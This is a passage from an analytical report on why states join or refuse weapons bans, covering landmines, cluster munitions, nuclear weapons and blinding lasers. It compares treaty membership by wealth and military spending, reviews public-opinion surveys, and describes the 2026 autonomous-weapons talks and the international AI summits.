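Nine rows are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons both build on the 1925 protocol, which drew on much older rules against poison. The campaigners against cluster munitions had learned from the landmine treaty. One successful ban made the next more likely, regardless of how much armies needed the weapon.

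Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which states accepted each ban, and this can bias their judgement of which states relied on the weapon. Because the United States accepted the laser ban, its Army's lack of doctrine for laser weapons looks like proof that it could do without them. If it had refused, its long investment in them would look like proof that it needed them. The risk of bias is greatest for Russia and China, whose war plans are mostly secret. The evidence that they rely on mines, cluster munitions and cyber weapons comes from their stocks and conduct, and it is hard to keep their refusal to sign from influencing how that evidence is read. Without the Russian and Chinese entries, the contrast between lasers and nuclear weapons remains, but the case that states rely on landmines and cluster munitions depends on disputed American evidence.

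How each weapon is defined also affects the comparison. The laser row covers only lasers designed to blind, because negotiators limited the ban to those to protect the lasers that armies needed. When diplomats define a weapon as the part of a technology that the major powers can do without, low reliance and a ban go together almost automatically.

Finally, governments tried to restrict every weapon in the table. Rifles and machine guns have never faced a serious attempt at a worldwide ban, probably because every army depends on them. Adding them would make reliance look like a stronger predictor of whether a ban succeeds, but it wouldn't show what happens when campaigners try to ban a weapon that armies need. Vaynman and Volpe give a similar reason for leaving semiconductors and engines out of their set. States had little incentive to limit these technologies, so counting the absence of a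 treaty as a success for the theory would have made it look better supported than it was.

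## Which states join bans and which stay out

Comparing states gives a larger sample than comparing five weapons, since each of the 193 members of the United Nations can choose whether to join these treaties. It also separates power from wealth, which people tend to confuse when they say that powerful countries escape bans. The United States has both, India has a large military budget but a poor population, and Luxembourg is very rich but has hardly any army.

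### Nineteen states and four treaties

The first ten rows of the table below are the largest military spenders of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). The last nine rows and the United States are the ten states with the highest output per person in the IMF's 2026 estimates, leaving out states with fewer than 100,000 people. All nineteen states have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, so the table has no column for it.

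| State | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | GDP per person, 2026 ($) | Nuclear weapons | Landmine ban | Cluster munition ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 95,000 | Holder | No | No | No |
| China | 336 | 15,000 | Holder | No | No | No |
| Russia | 190 | 20,000 | Holder | No | No | No |
| Germany | 114 | 66,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | 92 | 3,000 | Holder | No | No | No |
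| Britain | 89 | 61,000 | Holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | 84 | 7,000 | Neither | Yes, disputed | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 | 37,000 | Neither | No | No | No |
| France | 68 | 51,000 | Holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | 62 | 35,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | 35 | 75,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | 29 | 79,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
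| Singapore | 17 | 109,000 | Neither | No | No | No |
| Norway | 17 | 115,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Denmark | 15 | 83,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | 8 | 124,000 | Neither | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ireland | Under 6.4 | 128,000 | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luxembourg | Under 6.4 | 156,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iceland | Under 6.4 | 107,000 | Relies on an ally's | Yes | Yes | No |

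Ukraine counts as a party to the landmine ban despite its attempted suspension.

The next table gives the share of each group that has joined each treaty. It adds three groups in which alliances, dangerous neighbours or nuclear arms might matter more than money. The last row leaves out the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which belong to some of these treaties but are not UN members.

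| Group | Landmine ban | Cluster munition ban | Blinding laser protocol | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest military spenders | 50% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Ten richest states per person | 80% | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| 32 NATO members | 81% | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| 14 states with a land border with Russia | 21% | 7% | 86% | 14% |
| Nine nuclear-armed states | 22% | 22% | 89% | 0% |
| All 193 UN members | 82% | 56% | 57% | 37% |

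The ten richest states joined the landmine ban at about the same rate as everyone else, and they joined the cluster munitions ban at a rate well above average. Big military spenders tend to stay out. Although 82 per cent of UN members have joined the landmine ban, the five big spenders outside it account for 57 per cent of the world's military spending.

With only ten states in each group, replacing one can change the results. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and if a stricter definition of a microstate excluded it, Israel would take its place and the share of rich states in each conventional ban would fall to 70 per cent. The gaps between the groups could also be due to chance. Leaving out the United States, which is in both groups, eight of nine rich states joined the landmine ban, compared with five of nine big spenders. If joining were unrelated to the grouping, the rich states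 would still lead by at least that much about 15 per cent of the time. For cluster munitions, the figure is about 7 per cent.

### Neighbours and allies

Comparing pairs of similar states is more informative than comparing averages. Japan and South Korea are both fairly rich, depend on an American alliance, and spend heavily on their forces, but Japan joined the two conventional bans and South Korea joined neither. Japan is an island country, while South Korea has a fortified land border with North Korea, and mines are mainly useful against an army that arrives by land.

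Norway and Singapore are about equally rich, and each spent about 17 billion dollars on its armed forces in 2025. Norway joined both conventional bans and led the talks on cluster munitions, while Singapore stayed out of both. Norway is in NATO, whereas no ally is bound by treaty to defend Singapore. But Singapore also has an arms industry, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists the country among the non-members that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show whether Singapore's lack of a treaty ally or its arms industry mattered more.

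The effect of a dangerous neighbour is clearest around Russia. Before the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, eight of the fourteen states that border Russia by land belonged to the landmine treaty. Norway, Belarus and Ukraine are the three that remain. Sharing a border with Russia is only a rough measure of danger, though. Kazakhstan and Mongolia are on good terms with Moscow, yet they have stayed out of both conventional bans while joining the nuclear ban.

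Elsewhere, rivals such as India and Pakistan or the two Koreas tend to stay out together. A list of non-members' positions compiled by officials for the landmine treaty (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) still includes Armenia's 1997 statement that it would join only if its neighbours made a similar commitment. Azerbaijan has not joined. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) names nine states in the Middle East and North Africa that remain outside, among them Israel, Egypt, Syria and Iran. In such cases, two governments might each be willing to give up mines if the other did so at the same time. That is hard to arrange under the treaty, which permits no reservations, so Armenia cannot join on condition that Azerbaijan does too.

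Alliance with a nuclear power makes it easier for states to join conventional weapons bans but keeps them out of the nuclear ban. The four big spenders that joined both conventional bans (Germany, Britain, France and Japan) are all American allies, so each could expect to fight beside forces that kept these weapons, as Britain did when it gave up the M85. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, and seven of the ten richest states either hold nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia were missing from the treaty's first review conference. Alliance does not explain every absence. Switzerland voted for the text in 2017 but has not signed it, and Singapore cast the only abstention.

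The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that states have joined the nuclear ban about as quickly as they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention when those treaties were the same age. Unlike the nuclear ban, however, both older treaties included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from the start.

The laser protocol reverses the usual pattern. Every large military spender and every rich state is a party, but only 57 per cent of UN members are. Most of the absent states have no blinding lasers and no plans for any, so they cannot be staying out because they rely on them. More likely, a small foreign ministry has little reason to work on a protocol that would change nothing at home. The states outside a ban therefore include both governments that refuse it and governments that have not made joining a priority.

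UN votes are an even worse guide to which states join bans. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, twenty non-members regularly vote for the annual resolution supporting the treaty. They include China and Thailand, and Thailand has recently used cluster munitions.

### Who attends the talks

Wealth has more effect on how states take part in negotiations than on whether they join treaties. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, collected attendance records from thirteen disarmament processes and forums between 2010 and 2014. *The Technologies of Violence and Global Inequality*, by its director (Nash 2015), reports that the poorer a country's income group, the less likely it was to attend a meeting, hold office there or make a statement of its own. Poorer countries also sent smaller delegations. At the specialised sessions of Non-Proliferation Treaty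 meetings, on average only 1 per cent of the poorest parties spoke, and at some sessions none did.

Nash had earlier run the campaign against cluster munitions and wanted poorer states to have more say, but attendance is easy to count, which makes the counts hard to slant. The figures do not establish that attendance changes results. A delegate can attend a meeting without influencing it, and Nash notes that some poorer states have gained influence by using their veto in consensus forums.

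Governments that help to negotiate a treaty can shape it around their own armies, which makes it easier for them to join. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, exempts sensor-guided shells, which suited Germany, France and Sweden, and allows joint operations with non-members, which suited America's allies. Some of the rich states' 80 per cent joining rate may therefore come from their influence over the text rather than a greater willingness to disarm.

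Article 36 found that attendance by richer and poorer states was closest to equal at the conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which led to the nuclear ban. Poorer states had a real part in that treaty and have joined it in large numbers, but Ireland is the only one of the ten richest states to have joined. Broad attendance can produce a stronger text, but it did not bring in the governments whose defence plans the treaty condemns.

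### Whether a treaty changes its members

It is unclear whether the cluster munitions treaty led states to destroy their stockpiles, just as it is unclear whether it stopped production. Only 41 parties had stockpiles to destroy, and according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 15 of them finished before the treaty took effect for them. Some of the 15 were probably preparing to join, in which case the treaty did influence them. Others may have stopped wanting the weapon and joined afterwards because joining meant giving up nothing they wanted.

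Statisticians call this problem selection. In general:

difference in conduct between members and non-members = effect of the treaty on its members + difference that would have existed without the treaty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 states have little interest in nuclear weapons and each has a 2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given decade. The other 20 are tempted, and each has a 30 per cent chance. A treaty that has no effect on any state's behaviour attracts 76 of the first group and four of the second. About 3 per cent of its members will start programmes in that decade, against 24 per cent of the states outside. The treaty appears to cut the risk by six-sevenths, but the whole difference comes from which states joined.

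Researchers can remove this false effect by comparing similar states, if they can tell which states were tempted. Governments hide that, so researchers usually rely on military disputes, lasting rivalries, and access to nuclear technology as imperfect stand-ins.

Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty has run into this difficulty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen quantitative studies in 2016. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that six of them found the treaty was associated with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

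Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to account for selection more directly. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing its government was to bind itself, and compared members and non-members with similar scores. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but the score is a weak point because a government may willingly sign agreements on trade or the environment and still want a bomb.

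CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives several reasons why the treaty might restrain its members. Inspections reduce uncertainty about other states' actions and make cheating riskier, and domestic politics can also hold a government to its promise. CSIS adds that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That record is impressive, but North Korea was separating plutonium while it was still a party, and it left before its first test. If states leave when they are ready to break a rule, the remaining members will always appear compliant. Similarly, Poland withdrew from the landmine ban before starting to make mines, so its production will not count as a breach.

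Pressure from allies complicates the estimates further. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, the year before American threats made it cancel its plutonium plant. In a data set, it counts as a member that abandoned its programme, which makes the treaty look effective even though American pressure was much of the reason. But South Korea was also tempted to build nuclear weapons when it joined, and a treaty that takes in many such states will look less effective than it is.

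A treaty may also restrain states that never join it, by making their neighbours less threatening. Comparing members with non-members would then understate its effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has very few non-members to compare. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. One would expect this whether the treaty works or merely attracts states that did not want nuclear weapons.

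These studies measure the treaty's effect on states that had agreed to do without the weapons. They provide little evidence about the major powers, because the treaty let the United States, Russia and China keep theirs.

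## What surveys show about public support for bans

Governments may ban weapons because people find them abhorrent, whatever armies think of them. Campaigns and protests are evidence of abhorrence, but they mostly reflect the views of people who chose to speak up. Surveys also include people who don't campaign or protest. If abhorrence decides which weapons governments ban, the weapons the public finds most abhorrent should tend to be the banned ones.

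### How Americans rank weapons

For *Too brutal for war* (2026), the political scientists David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to judge strikes in an imagined war. In the scenario, Japan, an American ally, is fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the US military is considering an attack on a Chinese or Russian factory that builds weapons for warships.

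The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated all twenty strikes on a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, and chose one from each pair. The random variation let them separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of the damage it would do.

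When deaths and the chance of success were equal, respondents rated cyber and conventional strikes highest, cluster munitions a little lower, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons much lower. Using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one lowered approval by 0.91 points. Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57, and raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent increased it by only 0.18. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than a non-nuclear one, 76 per cent still chose the non-nuclear strike.

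Allison and colleagues conclude that people judge weapons partly by category. Fear of a counterattack does not explain the ranking well, because about 87 per cent of respondents expected one after a conventional strike and 88 per cent after a chemical strike. However, the survey did not measure how bad respondents expected the counterattack to be, and a nuclear one would be the worst.

The vague wording about deaths causes another problem, because respondents told that a nuclear strike would kill "some" people may not believe it. The results suggest that this happened. Changing "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points, but approval of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Part of what looks like revulsion at nuclear weapons may therefore be an expectation that they will kill more people than the survey stated.

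### How firm the aversion to nuclear weapons is

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found a much weaker aversion to nuclear use in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked about 750 Americans how the United States should destroy an al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, in a scenario where conventional and nuclear strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that would lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

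This is a problem for the theory of a nuclear taboo, according to which people reject nuclear weapons even when they work better. The 2023 results fit the theory better, but differences between the two experiments explain part of the gap. China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike Al Qaeda. Respondents had five alternatives to the nuclear strike in 2023, compared with one in 2013. The nuclear strike also had a smaller advantage in 2023, at 95 per cent against 65.

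Sagan and Valentino later designed a scenario that resembled President Truman's choice in 1945 but was set in a war with Iran. A majority of Americans backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Yet in a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans wanted the law never to permit another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. People can support a rule in general and drop it when a scenario puts their own country's soldiers at risk. Researchers have run variations on the Iran scenario since 2019, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) concludes from them that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that their answers depend on context and on the individual.

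It is even uncertain which weapons the public is most averse to. A 2023 study by Michal Smetana and colleagues found that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Smetana's *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* found that Russians had similar worries about nuclear and conventional strikes on NATO, above all about civilian casualties.

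### Support for the nuclear ban treaty

In July 2020, 66 per cent of Americans said that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World*. Support for the treaty that would abolish them depends more on what people have just read.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a survey experiment on 1,219 Americans in August 2019. One group read only a short description of the treaty, and 64.7 per cent of them wanted the United States to join. Other groups also read a criticism of it.

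| What respondents also read | Change in support for joining (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| The United States needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| A message about the views of a social group | −10.4 |
| The treaty would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

The first, second and fourth messages came from the US government's case against the treaty. Either of the two strongest was enough to turn a clear majority for the ban into a minority. None of the messages did much to change respondents' dislike of nuclear weapons themselves.

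Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the main results. They also found that women started out more favourable to the treaty than men (72 against 58 per cent), but that the security argument cut women's support by 28 points and men's by about 8.

The same team surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know*, report that 75 per cent wanted their government to join the treaty and that the government's criticisms did not affect support. Japan still has not joined. So even public support that withstands government criticism is not enough to bring a state into a ban when its defence depends on an ally's nuclear weapons.

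Question wording affects measured support even without a government message. In a 2019 YouGov poll for the campaign group NuclearBan.US, Americans were asked to choose between two policies. 49 per cent wanted the United States to work with other nuclear-armed countries to eliminate the weapons "in line with the new treaty", while 32 per cent wanted it to keep ignoring the treaty. Respondents could also answer that they didn't know, which probably explains part of the difference from the 64.7 per cent.

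### The public ranking and the legal record

For each weapon, the table lists the 2023 approval ratings, the major powers' reliance on it, and its legal outcome. Question marks again mean the evidence is thin or divided.

| Weapon | Approval compared with a conventional strike | Did the major powers rely on it? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) | Yes | No binding limit |
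| Cluster munitions | −0.24 | Yes? | Ban without the major powers |
| Chemical weapons | −0.73 | No? | Ban that includes the major powers |
| Biological weapons | −0.76 | No? | Ban that includes the major powers |
| Nuclear weapons | −0.91 | Yes | Unequal limits |

Public dislike matches the law for four of the five weapons. Americans dislike chemical and biological weapons, which their government has renounced, much more than cluster munitions, which it has kept. When Allison and colleagues asked about bans directly, more than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions.

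Nuclear weapons are the large exception. Respondents disliked them most, but the major powers keep them. Here too, states' reliance on a weapon fits the outcomes better than stigma does. It matches all five weapons, though three of those matches are uncertain.

Even the four matches are weaker evidence for stigma than they look. The respondents answered in 2023, decades after the United States had renounced chemical and biological weapons, and may have learned from the treaties which weapons to dislike. Opinion seems to have been more permissive before those bans. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) draws on surveys of soldiers from the Second World War, in which up to 91 per cent supported using chemical weapons against Japan. That figure combines the 24 per cent who would have used them first with the 67 per cent who would have used them only in retaliation. Soldiers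 who had breathed tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

The 2023 experiment also left out landmines and blinding lasers, which together would make the best test of stigma against reliance.

Respondents seem to see cyberattacks as precise and bloodless. Allison, Herzog and Sukin warn in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* that this view could change if AI-enabled attacks caused long disruption or physical harm to civilians.

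### Polls on limits for advanced AI

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since 2025, but mostly about rules for American companies and rarely about international limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) comes closest. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked US adults who should determine its development. The three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, with AI companies fourth. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Support for letting international scientists decide does not show that Americans would accept a treaty with inspectors that also binds China.

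Fewer people support stopping AI when they can choose a milder option. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Respondents then chose among four views of what American AI companies should do, and 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

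Support for a ban is higher in polls that describe only a ban. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from a progressive news site, concerns a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, compared several approaches and found that most voters preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules. A voter who backs a ban on superintelligence and slower work on all other AI could consistently give all these answers.

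Questions about China divide people more, and the result depends on how the pollster presents the trade-off:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.
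- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk.

In 2025 Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But in June 2026, 36 per cent told the Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 per cent named the United States. When people rate goals one at a time, though, competition matters less to them than safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly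 under half said the same about competing with China.

All three questions about the trade-off with China describe the United States slowing down alone. A treaty that China also kept would remove much of the risk of falling behind, so these answers may understate support for a shared limit. But the nuclear ban experiment suggests that official warnings about weak verification could quickly reduce that support. Finding out which effect would be larger would require a poll that describes a limit on both countries and how each would check the other.

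### What governments do with public opinion

Nuclear arms control shows that the support of a large majority can have little effect on policy. Shortly before New START expired in February 2026, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for two organisations that favour arms control. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, 91 per cent wanted a new agreement with Russia that would keep the limits or cut further. Among people who had voted for President Trump, 85 per cent wanted him to accept Russia's offer to observe the old limits for at least another year. The treaty lapsed without an agreement. The poll did not measure how much voters cared, and a president can ignore a majority view at little political risk if it decides few votes.

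Public opinion can still have some influence. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed the views of British members of parliament, and in which public opposition made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. Those experiments also involved hypothetical decisions, so they don't show that opinion has ever changed a government's position on a ban.

Surveys may also overstate how much people dislike a weapon. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) argues that some citizens privately support using these weapons but hide it for fear of disapproval. Others may object less in a real war, when they know the soldiers at risk or have just watched an attack on their own city.

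Most respondents in this research are American. The Japanese and Russian surveys show that opinion elsewhere can differ in strength and in how easily governments change it. None of the AI polls sampled people in China, whose government would have to consent to any limit that bound both China and the United States.

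## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Governments have agreed on more than a dozen texts about AI since 2023. Some concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the rest concern general-purpose AI or military AI more broadly. These texts provide a new test of the claim about powerful states because most of the theories described earlier predate the main decisions, so scholars could not have fitted those theories to the results.

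### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2013 a group of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They met informally from 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven voluntary principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by 2026, without settling whether it would be a treaty.

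The experts worked on a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander cannot predict or control. They would allow all others under conditions, such as limits on the types of target and on where and how long the weapon operates. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for a stricter version that would also prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. Under its proposal, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself could stay in service, but an army could not send a drone into a town to find and attack people who match a profile.

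The prohibition tier adds little to the law, because general rules already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The conditions on lawful weapons would change the law more, so armies have more reason to resist them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change the law most, and the United States and Russia have never accepted it.

Most governments wanted to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, for consultations open to every UN member. In October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Ireland led a plan for experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol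 that year. Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but the account quotes enough of the successive drafts to show what each concession gave up.

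| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly codifies existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
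| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The conference adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a complete instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only its elements. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. As in 2023, the parties have not agreed whether the instrument will be legally binding, and they will decide that after the experts finish, again by consensus.

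Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The United States wanted voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks about them. Diplomats told the Guardian that the United States, unlike Russia, was looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

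*China* said it was willing to have a new protocol, according to the same summary, but agreeing to one may restrict it little. In 2018 China supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its working paper that year defined them very narrowly. A weapon qualified only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, and few armies would want such a weapon.

*European governments* disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a treaty. Britain had not backed the Irish statement and resisted binding rules. France and Germany had joined the October call. In Geneva, however, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument", according to Politico reporting cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Guardian counted both countries among the states that preferred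 a non-binding agreement.

*The Red Cross* had asked for binding rules within a year, and said afterwards that it regretted the outcome.

Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. All four have advanced arms industries and a dangerous neighbour or rival. Such states also tended to stay out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, although Japan joined both.

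The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, before the conference, which suggests that the United States expects to rely on autonomous weapons. But the United States was already rejecting a treaty in the 2010s, when its forces had few such weapons. If reliance is to explain that position, it must include weapons that a state expects to need, which are harder to identify in advance. Ukraine's position is also difficult to explain by reliance. Few armies depend more on drones, yet the Guardian listed Ukraine among the governments that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. However, a government can safely offer such support when it expects Russia to block the protocol.

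### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that campaigners had copied a model that does not fit autonomous weapons.

Unlike a ban on landmines, a ban on autonomous weapons has no clear category of weapon to cover. An army can collect and destroy its landmines, but engineers can add autonomy to a drone, a tank or a missile with software, and an observer often cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

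Rosert and Sauer also doubt the campaign's main argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Mines never can, but software may improve, which would weaken the argument. Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. The last mismatch is in military value. Armies could do without most of the weapons in the earlier campaigns, but they expect autonomy to let them act faster than an enemy and keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links. Rosert and Sauer recommend a general duty to keep humans in control of the use of force instead of a ban on a type of weapon.

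Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic had already answered part of this in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). They argued that the laser protocol is a good model because governments banned one use of a technology and left the others alone. They accepted that autonomous weapons would affect warfare much more widely than blinding lasers, but thought this made a ban more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but it does not make the major powers more likely to accept one. In 1995 they agreed largely because they could do without blinding lasers.

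The campaign has changed its framing and now asks states to ban some systems and require meaningful human control over the rest. This is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended, and the two-tier draft has the same structure. If the old framing had been the main obstacle, the new one should have brought the United States or Russia closer to a treaty. Neither moved in November 2026, which suggests that they objected to being bound at all.

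Others reply that nobody has yet tried the most important part of the landmine model, which is leaving the consensus forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Løvold thinks supporters must now go elsewhere. They would start with a large group. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the retreat of France and Germany suggests that some of these states want a treaty only if the major powers accept it too.

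### Summits and voluntary declarations

General-purpose AI came onto the diplomatic agenda in November 2023, when Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park. Russia did not take part, but the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned a regular scientific report on the risks, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads.

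The summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to setting a limit on AI. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define thresholds of severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on such thresholds, but China did not sign it.

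Later summits dealt less with catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, supported a statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, 88 countries and organisations, including the three major powers, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Support grew partly because more governments and organisations were invited, but governments also find it easier to sign a text that requires little of them.

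Fear of a precedent and a change of government explain the United States' refusal to sign the Paris statement better than reliance on AI does, since signing would not have required it to give up anything. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

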